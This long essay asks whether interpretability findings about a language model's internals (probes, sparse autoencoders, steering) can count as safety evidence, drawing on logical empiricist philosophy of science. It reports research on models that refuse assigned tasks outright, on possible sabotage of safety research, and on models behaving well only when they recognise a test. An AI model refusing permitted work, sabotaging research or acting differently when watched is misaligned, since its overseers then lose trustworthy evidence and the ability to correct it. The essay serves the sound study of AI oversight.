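# Do claims about a neural network's internals count as evidence that an AI system is safe?

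## What are features and circuits, and what do safety claims say?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants and coding agents. Researchers describe these networks in terms of "features" and "circuits", and some developers now cite such descriptions when they argue that a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, lists interpretability work, alongside simulated scenarios and monitoring, among the investigations that found no evidence of dangerous goals. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions can support a claim about how a system will act, or whether only its behaviour can.

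### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation. Text goes in as numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the result on. The multipliers are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed until somebody trains the network again. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and later layers can use what earlier layers added. Anyone with full access to a model can read its weights and activations exactly, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

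Researchers first hoped that each neuron, a single entry in a layer's list, would stand for one concept. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, according to evidence surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A common explanation, which the paper treats as a hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each such combination is a direction in the space of possible activations.

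Take a network with only three neurons. A researcher feeds it many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), the blog's candidate for a "cat direction". To turn this into a measuring stick, the researcher divides each entry by the length of the arrow, $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.87$, which leaves an arrow of length 1: (0.92, 0, 0.40). A new text now produces the activations (1.0, 0.5, 0.2). Its projection onto the direction is the sum of the products, entry by entry:

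$$(1.0 \times 0.92) + (0.5 \times 0) + (0.2 \times 0.40) = 1.00$$

Another text produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and scores 0.21. It activates the middle neuron strongly, but the cat direction has a zero there, so that neuron adds nothing to the score. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have thousands of entries per layer.

Researchers often subtract as well as average. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used sixteen pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. It averaged the differences between the two sets of activations, which removed whatever the prompts in each pair had in common. The resulting score is as exact as the activations it is computed from, but what it measures is a matter of interpretation. In the cat example, the texts the researcher chose for being about cats may also be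 about pets, so the score could be measuring either.

A feature is a property that researchers take a network to represent, and they usually identify it with a direction of this kind. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to predict the presence of a concept and also have a causal effect on the associated behaviour. The field often uses the term more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes the property it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Anyone with access to the network can inspect a vehicle, but any account of its content is a theory. There are also doubts about whether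 a second search of the same network would find the same directions.

### The instruments

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The cat score becomes a probe once someone picks a threshold above which a text counts as being about cats. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Heidari and colleagues built probes for "this is an evaluation" that scored above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six openly available models. This shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The test compared real users' chat prompts with items from an honesty benchmark, so a probe could also have succeeded by detecting differences in style.

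A sparse autoencoder does not need anybody to name the property in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $D$ the dictionary of directions and $z$ the amount of each direction, nearly always zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

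The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the sum of the amounts, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The dictionary typically has several times as many entries as $h$ has numbers. The entries are unlabelled at first, so people, or other language models, look at the texts on which an entry is most active and write a label for it. They therefore guess at an entry's content after the dictionary has been learned, whereas a probe's designer makes that guess before training the probe.

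A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out an identifiable part of a network's computation. Barez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that reads the sequence A B C A B and should predict C. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) do this together. One copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. The other uses the final B to find that position and raises the probability of C as the next token. In larger models the mechanism is messier. Unlike a claim about a feature, which concerns only what the feature represents, a claim about a circuit concerns how the network gets its result.

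Researchers test such claims with interventions, which change activations while the model runs. In ablation, they replace a component's activations with a reference value, such as zero or an average, and see what the model can no longer do. Suppose a model solves 80% of a class of problems, but only 20% after they ablate a circuit. By Barez and colleagues' formula, the circuit's necessity score is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything else.

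Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. For example, adding half a unit of the cat direction raises the second text above from 0.21 to 0.71. The researcher then checks whether the output turns to cats. Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the evaluation side of their direction and had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how plainly the outputs acknowledged a test. The average rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. So the direction can influence what a model writes, but it is harder to establish whether the model ordinarily relies on it. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a behaviour such as refusal may not be the only way the model represents that behaviour, or may be only part of how it does so.

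### What a safety hypothesis claims

A safety hypothesis is a claim about how a system would act in a stated range of conditions, most of them untested. One example is the claim that a model would not sabotage its work when it judges that it is unobserved. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, on its own initiative, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gives the example of a model altering the results of safety research.

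Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for this directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They put four models (three from Anthropic, one from OpenAI) into simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Each task left openings for deliberately poor work, and in some tasks the model had to help make itself less inclined toward self-preservation. The researchers found no sabotage, although two of the Anthropic models often refused tasks outright. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one that humans reviewed was a false alarm.

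That is evidence about four models on a limited set of tasks, but the hypothesis also covers work that nobody has yet given the model, including jobs with higher stakes than those developers now hand over. No test suite can cover all of it. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) notes that the space of possible inputs is usually too large for exhaustive testing. The hypothesis also includes the condition that the model *judges itself* unobserved, which testers can't guarantee even if they hide the monitoring. Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping notice, and their scenarios may never have produced that confidence. To know whether the condition held in a given run, testers need some way to find out how the model interpreted its situation.

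Anthropic similarly concedes that if a misaligned model had decided it could not risk getting caught, its good conduct even in high-stakes use "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". The company considers such a strategy very unlikely in current models, mainly because it would expect to have seen earlier, clumsier failures. It adds that a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models offers further reassurance, so it uses a claim about internals where behavioural evidence is insufficient.

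### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Much of the evidence about it comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In this reasoning, a model sometimes remarks that a scenario looks staged. In the AI Security Institute's study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first and 12.7% when it did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% and 26.5% of cases, respectively.

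A model that recognises tests may behave well in them for reasons that do not carry over to ordinary use. A clean test record is equally consistent with a model that does not sabotage and one that refrains only when it suspects a test. But recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which editing a model's reasoning about tests shifted its safety-relevant behaviour, and another in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers. Test awareness therefore makes good behaviour hard to interpret, but does not show that it is a pretence.

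Testers also cannot assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. Donnelly and colleagues distinguish verbalised from unverbalised awareness and report figures from the AI Security Institute in which two measures of awareness moved in opposite directions. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen sharply. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect check, because a model may work out the answer only when someone asks.

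Activations can also be examined, but they do not match the text closely. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's score with the rating of each output, prompt by prompt, and the correlation was below 0.19 in every model. It is therefore unclear which of the two, if either, tracks recognition. Developers still use such tools. According to Transformer's April 2026 article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so in its scratchpad. Relying on that figure assumes that internal readings count as evidence.

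### Three answers

Some hold that claims about internals are evidence in their own right. Along these lines, Kästner and Crook argue that predicting a system's behaviour on new inputs requires knowing how its parts work together, since nobody can test everything. They point to CLIP, an image-recognition model that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers then found neurons in the model that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. By the same reasoning, a model disposed to sabotage must have some machinery for recognising an opportunity and acting on it, so searching for that machinery provides evidence about whether the model has this disposition, even in situations that tests don't cover.

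A stricter view holds that only behavioural consequences count. People need to know what the system will do, so a probe score matters only to the extent that such scores have predicted behaviour. On this view, claims about what the model "represents" add nothing to that record of prediction. Barez and colleagues report a result that gives this view some support. AI agents with activation-reading tools predicted how models would behave in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcripts. This failure of present tools does not rule out better ones, but people who expect internals to add something still need to make their case.

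Others would accept claims about a network's internals as evidence of safety once those claims meet certain conditions. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that internal structure explains something only after researchers have confirmed its effects on what the system does. One condition might be that intervening on the internals changes the behaviour in the predicted way. Another might be that the method behind the claim has worked on models whose flaws the researchers planted themselves. A defender of the stricter view can reply that these are still behavioural tests. That reply raises an older dispute in the philosophy of science, over whether theoretical terms mean anything beyond the observations that support them.

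Suppose a model works honestly throughout a test, and a probe for "nobody is watching" gives a high score the whole time. Someone who takes internal claims as evidence outright will say that the condition in the hypothesis held and that the model passed. Someone who counts only behaviour will ask what models did when the score was high in the past, and will give this run as much weight as that record supports. Someone who accepts internal claims only under certain conditions will ask how the probe did on models where researchers already knew the answer before saying anything about this one.

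## Can theoretical terms be replaced by observational ones?

People who count only behavioural consequences as evidence have predecessors among the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers and scientists, many of them in 1920s Vienna, who wanted to tie every scientific claim to possible observations. Words like "electron" gave them trouble because nobody sees an electron. Physicists seem to use the word mainly to infer some observations from others, and if that is its only use, they could perhaps do without it. The same argument applies to "evaluation awareness". A researcher may use the term to predict a model's behaviour from the wording of a prompt, and it isn't obvious why she shouldn't connect the two directly.

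### Two vocabularies

Rudolf Carnap, the movement's leading logician, divided scientific terms into two groups. Observational terms, such as "blue" or "is warmer than", apply to things people can check by looking or by a simple measurement. Theoretical terms, such as "force" or "mass", get their meaning from the laws in which they occur. Carnap had once hoped to define every scientific term by observational ones. He gave this up in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), partly because he could not define words for dispositions, such as "soluble", in this way. He also conceded that tests can only confirm a scientific statement by degrees and never completely verify it, because it has endlessly many consequences for future observations.

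By 1956 Carnap had settled on a looser arrangement, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories*. A science has an observational language, a theoretical language for its laws, and correspondence rules that link them. One of Carnap's rules is that if one visible body is heavier than another, then the mass at the first body's location is greater than the mass at the second's. Such rules give meaning to the laws, which would otherwise be uninterpreted formulas, and let scientists derive predictions and test the theory. The rules only partly fix the meaning of a theoretical term, so scientists can add more rules when they invent new instruments. A rule may also be statistical, such as that a certain observable event occurs with a probability of 0.8 given a certain theoretical state. Carnap thought psychology especially needed statistical rules.

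A correspondence rule also has an unstated condition that nothing is interfering. Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) gives the example of a magnetic needle that swings when current flows in a nearby wire. The swing indicates a current, except during a magnetic storm. Carnap took such exceptions as typical of theoretical terms, since no observation settles for certain whether they apply.

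In interpretability, a correspondence rule (or bridge principle) might be "if this probe scores above 0.8, the model probably represents the prompt as a test". The score is observational in the relaxed sense that physicists use, because anyone with the model and the probe can compute the same number. "Represents the prompt as a test" is theoretical. Carnap's division therefore puts activations and probe scores on the observational side with refusals, so it does not separate behaviour from internals. Someone who eliminated every theoretical term could still use activations to predict what a model will do.

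### The theoretician's dilemma

Carl Hempel, another logical empiricist, began by asking why scientists use theoretical terms. Wood usually floats on water and iron usually sinks, but some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. The concept of specific gravity, an object's weight divided by its volume, gives a better law: a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. This law covers the exceptions and applies to every solid and liquid. Hempel treated specific gravity as theoretical to keep the example simple. To use the law, someone weighs and measures the body and the liquid, calculates their specific gravities and predicts whether the body will float. The procedure starts and ends with observations. And because "specific gravity" has a definition, scientists can replace it with "weight divided by volume" without losing anything.

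Some psychologists thought that their own science should go the same way. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist, described a causal chain of three links: an observable event, an inner state and an observable response. If the event determines the state and the state determines the response, then a law connects the event with the response, and psychologists can study that law without the digression through the middle. Hempel turned this line of thought into an argument, which runs as follows with its assumption about purpose written out:

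1. The purpose of theoretical terms is to establish definite connections among observations.
2. If they serve this purpose, then a law that links the observations directly could replace them, so they are unnecessary.
3. If they do not serve it, they are certainly unnecessary.
4. They either serve it or they do not.
5. Therefore theoretical terms are unnecessary.

Nobody will object to the claims that terms either serve their purpose or don't, and that useless terms are unnecessary. The assumption about purpose and the claim that a direct law is always available are open to dispute. The claim about direct laws is not obvious. "Specific gravity" could be replaced by its definition, but most theoretical terms, such as "electron", have no definition to put in their place.

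Hempel nevertheless found a proof. If a theory, together with its correspondence rules, lets a scientist derive one observational statement, $O_2$, from another, $O_1$, then the theory implies the conditional "if $O_1$, then $O_2$", which contains no theoretical terms. The collection of all observational statements that the theory implies includes every such conditional, so it permits exactly the same derivations from one observation to another as the theory does. This collection is infinite and unordered, but two results in logic give it a better form.

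### Craig's theorem and the Ramsey sentence

William Craig published the first of these in 1953. He assumed that a mechanical procedure can identify the theory's axioms and its theoretical terms. A machine can then list the theory's theorems one by one and keep those that contain only observational terms. This list can't yet serve as a set of axioms, because checking whether a sentence is on it might never end. So the machine writes the first theorem once, the second twice with an "and" in between, the third three times, and so on. To check a candidate that repeats a sentence forty times, the machine runs the list to the fortieth theorem and compares the two. The resulting axioms contain no theoretical terms and imply exactly the observational theorems of the old theory.

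Craig's method is hopeless as a way of doing science. It always produces infinitely many axioms, even where a handful would do, and Craig himself remarked that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". The method also needs the original theory to generate the axioms.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had described a neater device in 1929. Write the whole theory, correspondence rules included, as one long statement $T(t_1,\ldots,t_n;\,o_1,\ldots,o_m)$, where the $t$'s are its theoretical terms and the $o$'s its observational ones. Replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there is" in front:

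$$\exists X_1 \ldots \exists X_n\; T(X_1,\ldots,X_n;\,o_1,\ldots,o_m)$$

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose individual sentences have no complete meaning outside the story.

*Theoretical Terms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences. The theory implies its Ramsey sentence, so whatever follows from the Ramsey sentence also follows from the theory. Conversely, suppose an observational statement follows from the theory. The derivation uses nothing about the theoretical terms except what the laws contain, so it works for anything that satisfies the laws. The Ramsey sentence guarantees that something does, so the observational statement follows from the Ramsey sentence too.

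Here is a toy theory of an evaluation-awareness feature. For any prompt $x$, let $c(x)$ be the number of test cues it contains, such as an obviously invented company name, and let $r(x)$ be the rate at which the model refuses over many runs. Both are observational. Let $a(x)$ be the level of the feature, which is theoretical. The theory has two laws, which hold for all prompts $x$ and $y$:

$$c(x) > c(y) \rightarrow a(x) > a(y)$$

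$$a(x) > a(y) \rightarrow r(x) > r(y)$$

More cues raise the feature, and a higher level of the feature raises refusals. To form the Ramsey sentence, replace $a$ with a variable:

$$\exists X\, \forall x\, \forall y\, \big[\big(c(x) > c(y) \rightarrow X(x) > X(y)\big) \wedge \big(X(x) > X(y) \rightarrow r(x) > r(y)\big)\big]$$

In words, there is some quantity that is higher whenever a prompt has more cues, and the model refuses more often whenever that quantity is higher. The quantity no longer has a name, so nothing suggests that it has to do with awareness.

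If this sentence is true, then a prompt with more cues always gets more refusals:

$$\forall x\, \forall y\, \big[c(x) > c(y) \rightarrow r(x) > r(y)\big]$$

Conversely, the law about cues and refusals implies the Ramsey sentence. Suppose the law is true, and let $X$ be the number of cues. Then the first half of the Ramsey sentence is trivially true, and the second half is the law itself. So the Ramsey sentence of this little theory is equivalent to a law that mentions only prompts and refusals, as Skinner would have predicted.

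Carnap later used Ramsey's device to separate a theory's claims about the world from its stipulations about words. He took the Ramsey sentence as the factual part. He regarded the remaining part, the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, then the theory is true", as a rule for using the theoretical terms. In the example, the rule is roughly that if some quantity behaves as the theory describes, it is called "evaluation awareness". On this view, a researcher who gives that label to a direction in a network's activations adds no fact to her findings. If she wants the label to imply more, such as that the model will behave differently once it is in real use, she has to add that as a further law and test it.

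Hempel did not think that Ramsey had eliminated theoretical entities, and noted that Ramsey never claimed to. The Ramsey sentence leaves out the theoretical quantity's name, but anyone who accepts the sentence is still committed to the existence of a quantity with certain effects, which may not be observable.

### What the replacements leave out

Hempel replied that the dilemma's assumption about purpose is false. Scientists also use theories to reach conclusions that are only probable, and the replacements can fail at this. In his toy theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, causes skin burns, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and has an ignition temperature of 30°C. Anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame once the surrounding air is warmer than 30°C. Hempel counted "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30°C" as the theoretical terms.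 The theory lists symptoms of white phosphorus, but no set of observations that would prove its presence.

A chemist finds a sample with all five symptoms. Using the theory, she concludes that it is probably white phosphorus and sensibly expects it to catch fire in a warm room. Yet the theory has no observational consequences beyond truths of logic, because it is compatible with a substance that has all five symptoms but is not phosphorus and does not burn. Craig's method therefore yields a system with no empirical content, from which she can predict nothing. The Ramsey sentence has no empirical content either, because it asserts that two properties exist that are related in the way the theory describes, and two properties that apply to nothing satisfy it.

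The same thing can happen with a theory about a feature. Suppose that whenever an evaluation-awareness feature is active, a probe scores high, a sparse-autoencoder entry labelled "tests" is active and the model refuses. The theory does not specify when the feature becomes active, so like Hempel's it has no purely observational consequences. Add some invented numbers. The feature is active in 20% of runs. In the other runs, the probe and the dictionary entry each give a false alarm 30% of the time, independently of each other, and the model refuses 10% of the time. Before looking at either instrument, a tester should expect a refusal with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. If both instruments respond, the probability that the feature is active becomes

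$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 0.74$$

and the probability of a refusal rises to about 0.76. Much of this increase depends on the independence of the false alarms, which is doubtful for two instruments that read the same activations. If they always gave false alarms together, the probability of a refusal would be only 0.51.

A critic can answer that even the figure of 0.76 can be calculated without referring to the feature. It is the share of runs in which both instruments respond and the model refuses, divided by the share in which both respond, so a complete table of how often each combination occurs would be enough. This is a good answer, and it works for any theory that assigns probabilities, because one can always sum over the theoretical possibilities to get probabilities for the observable ones alone. Hempel's example defeats Craig's device, which preserves only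 what the theory strictly implies, but it does not prove that good predictions require theoretical terms in principle.

But someone has to fill in the table, which has 2,047 independent entries when there are ten instruments instead of two. The theory requires only twelve numbers: how often the feature is active, ten false-alarm rates, and the rate of refusals when the feature is inactive. A tester with a few hundred runs can estimate those twelve, but she cannot fill in the table, and many of the combinations will never have come up. She can make forecasts for those only by assuming something about how the signs are related, here that they all depend on a single feature. If that assumption is wrong, her forecasts will be wrong in exactly the cases she could not check. Safety hypotheses are mostly about such cases, so that is where a theory about internals is most useful and also hardest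 to trust.

Israel Scheffler, and later Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela, defended versions of Hempel's claim that inductive reasoning needs theoretical terms. Herbert Bohnert and Wolfgang Stegmüller were among those who opposed it. Much depended on what it means for evidence to support a conclusion. In the phosphorus case, the symptoms support "this is white phosphorus", which implies "this will burn in a warm room". If "support" means "make highly probable", the symptoms also support the prediction, because whatever a claim implies is at least as probable as the claim. If "support" means "raise the probability of", they may not. For example, learning that a playing card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. So a finding about a network's internals that makes a theoretical claim more likely than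 before, but still not likely, may not raise the probability of a safety claim that follows from it.

Hempel also had practical reasons for keeping theoretical terms. If scientists leave a term's definition open, they can attach new instruments to it. If "temperature" meant the reading of a mercury thermometer, nothing would have a temperature above mercury's boiling point, and physicists would have to change the definition before they could measure the temperature of a furnace. Hempel admitted that they could change it, and that this argument does not prove theoretical terms indispensable. But he thought theoretical terms were fruitful because they prompt people to look for connections that nobody has observed yet.

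### Newman's objection

The Ramsey sentence of the toy theory is easy to satisfy, since the number of cues in the prompt can serve as $X$. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman identified the general problem in 1928, before anyone discussed Ramsey sentences. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's view that we learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman pointed out that one can define relations with any given structure on any collection that has enough members. Someone who is told only that a relation with a certain structure exists therefore learns only how many things there are.

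In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied this to Ramsey sentences. If the variables may stand for anything, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true as long as the theory's observational consequences are true and the world contains enough objects. This is awkward for structural realism, which John Worrall introduced in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall observed that form or structure survived when physicists replaced Fresnel's theory of light as a disturbance in an elastic ether with the theory of the electromagnetic field, and he wanted realists to believe in that structure. But if they state the structure as a Ramsey sentence, they seem to believe little more than that the predictions are correct. Saatsi (2005) describes the difficulty as one of unintended models, which are things that make the sentence true although nobody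 had them in mind. The count of cues is an unintended model of the toy theory, because the researcher meant a state of the network, but the count satisfies her sentence without anyone examining the network's internals.

The obvious remedy is to limit what the variables may stand for, for example by requiring $X$ to be the projection of one layer's activations onto a single direction. Then the number of cues no longer qualifies by itself, and the claim can be false. But the claim may still be too easy to satisfy. Heidari and colleagues did not search for a direction that fitted, but their sixteen pairs make only 32 prompts, while a layer has thousands of activations. For any ordering of so few prompts, there is nearly always a direction that produces it, so the existence of a suitable direction means very little. It means more if the researcher fixes the direction first and it still works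 on new prompts. Claims about circuits face a similar objection, because any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted.

Realists often propose a different restriction, allowing only properties that cause things. This blocks the trivial cases, but a claim about which properties are causes goes beyond structure and needs its own evidence. Interpretability researchers try to supply that evidence through ablation and steering.

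### Where observation ends

The argument so far has assumed that theoretical and observational terms can be separated, an assumption several philosophers attacked around 1960. Grover Maxwell began *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) with a story about Jones, a scientist who lives before the microscope and suspects that tiny creatures, "crobes", spread disease. He has people disinfect whatever the sick have handled, and within ten years the death rate falls by 40 per cent. Some philosophers call the crobes a useful fiction. The followers of a psychologist named Pelter accept that crobes may exist, but insist that Jones would have found all his laws sooner if he had left them out. Then somebody invents the microscope, and people see the crobes.

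Maxwell admitted that this was a parody and would not refute a careful opponent, but it does count against Pelter on one point. Nobody before Jones had any reason to try heating the belongings of the sick, and Jones tried it because he thought something alive was on them.

Maxwell's main argument is that seeing is continuous. People look through air, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one, and there is no natural point in this series where observation ends and theory begins. Molecules also form a series, from hydrogen, which nobody can see, to a diamond, which is a single molecule large enough to see. He concluded that any non-logical term, even "electron", could in principle become an observation term if people acquired the right sense organs.

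Carnap largely agreed about the continuum. He wrote that the line between observable and unobservable was highly arbitrary and that people could draw it wherever suited their purpose. For interpretability, it is convenient to count activations and probe scores as observable and anything beyond them as unobservable. But Maxwell's series does not fully extend to a probe for awareness, because nobody can check the probe by looking at a feature more directly, as microscopists can check a lens on things they also see with the naked eye. The nearest equivalent is to test the probe on a model in which researchers have planted the property.

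Hilary Putnam, also writing in 1962, objected that explaining "theoretical" as "unobservable" doesn't show what such terms have to do with theories. He also pointed out that observational words can apply to unobservable things, as when Newton used colour words in his theory that light consists of tiny particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a somewhat more serious objection and suggests that Carnap would have to distinguish two words "red", one for visible things and one for particles. "Aware" would benefit from a similar distinction. People call a model aware when it writes that a scenario looks like a test, and also when a probe scores high. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures, so using one word for both is risky.

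Norwood Russell Hanson went further and argued that theory affects observation itself. Tycho Brahe believed that the sun moves around the earth, and Kepler believed the opposite. Hanson claimed that the two men literally see different things when they watch a sunrise. Paul Feyerabend concluded that all terms are theoretical. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that theory affects observation, including observation of an AI system's behaviour. In the AI Security Institute's study, the automated grader and the human reviewers assessed the same transcripts and disagreed about which ones showed sabotage. "Sabotage" and "honest" are both theory-laden descriptions of conduct, so someone who trusts only behavioural evidence still has to interpret it.

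Criticism like this led philosophers to draw the line separately for each theory. David Lewis proposed that a term is theoretical for a given theory if that theory introduced it, while the other terms are ones people already understood. Under Joseph Sneed's stricter test, a term is theoretical for a theory if every way of finding out where it applies relies on one of the theory's own laws. Force is theoretical for Newtonian mechanics by this test, but distance is not. This leads to a circle, because checking a law that involves force requires measuring the force, which requires assuming some law of the theory.

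The toy theory has the same problem. A researcher can count cues and refusals without the theory, but she also needs a way to measure the level of the feature. Suppose she uses a probe that she trained by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't. That training assumes that test cues raise the feature, so she learns nothing if the probe then shows that such announcements raise it. She can still use the probe to test whether the feature raises refusals, and she can try it on quite different cues, where it might fail.

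Hempel later lost confidence in the kind of analysis he had used in 1958, calling it "misleading in several respects", though not strictly untenable (quoted in Lutz, *On Hempel on Hempel*). His reply to the dilemma still stands, because he had already allowed the "observational" vocabulary to be any set of terms that people understood beforehand and largely agreed on how to apply.

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, a view that keeps theoretical terms rather than translating or removing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theoretical Terms in Science*, he accepted a realist reading of scientific statements but denied that science aims at true theories. On this reading, a theory that mentions electrons is true only if there are electrons. But to accept the theory, one need believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that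 everything it implies about observable things is correct. Van Fraassen agreed with Maxwell that "observable" is vague, but replied that a vague word is usable if it has clear cases on both sides. The moons of Jupiter are observable, since an astronaut who went there could see them without a telescope. The possibility of people with new sense organs doesn't change what counts as observable, because the word means observable by us as we are, just as the Empire State Building doesn't count as portable because a giant could carry it.

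By this standard activations are unobservable because no one perceives them with unaided senses, even though anyone with access can print them out exactly. A constructive empiricist can still use a theory of features to design tests and predict refusals while suspending judgement on whether the network contains any such thing as evaluation awareness. But she needs a reason to trust the theory in untested cases, because a theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about everything observable, including what nobody ever observes. A safety hypothesis is likewise about conduct that people could observe but mostly have not, and inferring untested conduct from tested conduct is as hard for her as for someone who believes in features.

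## Can a theoretical statement be evidence, or only the readings behind it?

Suppose a developer's report on a new model includes the sentence "the model recognised the test". One reviewer accepts this as a finding and reasons from it. Another asks for the probe scores and won't consider anything else. The sentence belongs to a chain of five statements, in which researchers infer each one from its predecessor with the help of further assumptions:

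1. The activation vector is $v$.
2. The probe scores 0.93.
3. The feature is active.
4. The model represents this as a test.
5. The model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested.

Nobody objects to using the activation vector as evidence. Whether a statement like "the model represents this as a test" also counts as evidence depends on what evidence must be. Different philosophers have required it to be certain, agreed on, or known.

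### Protocol sentences and basic statements

In the early 1930s the Vienna Circle, the discussion group at the centre of logical empiricism, argued about which statements science rests on. Carnap proposed in 1932 that it rests on protocol sentences, which record a scientist's immediate experience and need no justification. This was attractive because people seem unable to be wrong about how things look to them. But nobody else can check such a report, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out. If a chemist describes how a litmus solution looked to her, her colleagues cannot tell whether they would use the same words for the same experience. Hempel later wanted observation reports to describe public facts instead, such as a pointer coinciding with a mark on a dial.

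Otto Neurath, a sociologist and economist in the Circle, gave up certainty altogether. His model protocol recorded that at 3.16 Otto said to himself that he had perceived a table in the room at 3.15. Otto may have misread the clock or imagined the table, so scientists may discard a protocol that conflicts with everything else they accept. Neurath compared them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never dock. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, objected that if scientists may discard any sentence, a consistent fairy tale is as good as physics. A defender of Neurath can answer that scientists need a reason to discard a protocol, and that physics, unlike a fairy tale, has to fit thousands of people's protocols. Within the year, Carnap moved some way towards Neurath's view. He came to think that any concrete statement about the physical world could serve as a protocol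 in suitable circumstances, an idea he credited to Karl Popper.

Popper set out his own version in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). Scientists test theories against basic statements, which report that an observable event occurs at a particular place and time. Experience may prompt people to accept a basic statement, but it cannot prove one. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because the words "glass" and "water" imply that the things they name behave in lawful ways. So investigators decide which basic statements to accept, much as a jury decides on a verdict, and they can reopen any of them by testing its further consequences. They stop at statements they readily agree on. Popper compared science to a building on piles in a swamp, whose builders stop driving the piles when they are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being.

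The vector and the score easily meet this standard, since anyone with access can recompute them. "The feature is active" might also meet it in a laboratory where everyone has come to trust the probe, but would stop meeting it once somebody found that the probe scores high on ordinary exam questions. Researchers do not currently agree enough on "the model represents this as a test" for that statement to meet the standard. A developer's own staff, who all use the same probe, may agree too early, so an outside reviewer should ask how hard anyone tried to refute the statement before the staff accepted it.

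### Evidence as knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. People use evidence to rule out hypotheses, compare explanations and raise probabilities. Evidence must consist of propositions to serve these purposes, but the propositions need not be about appearances or instrument readings. If a tester knows that the model represents a prompt as a test, that fact is part of her evidence, just as the score is.

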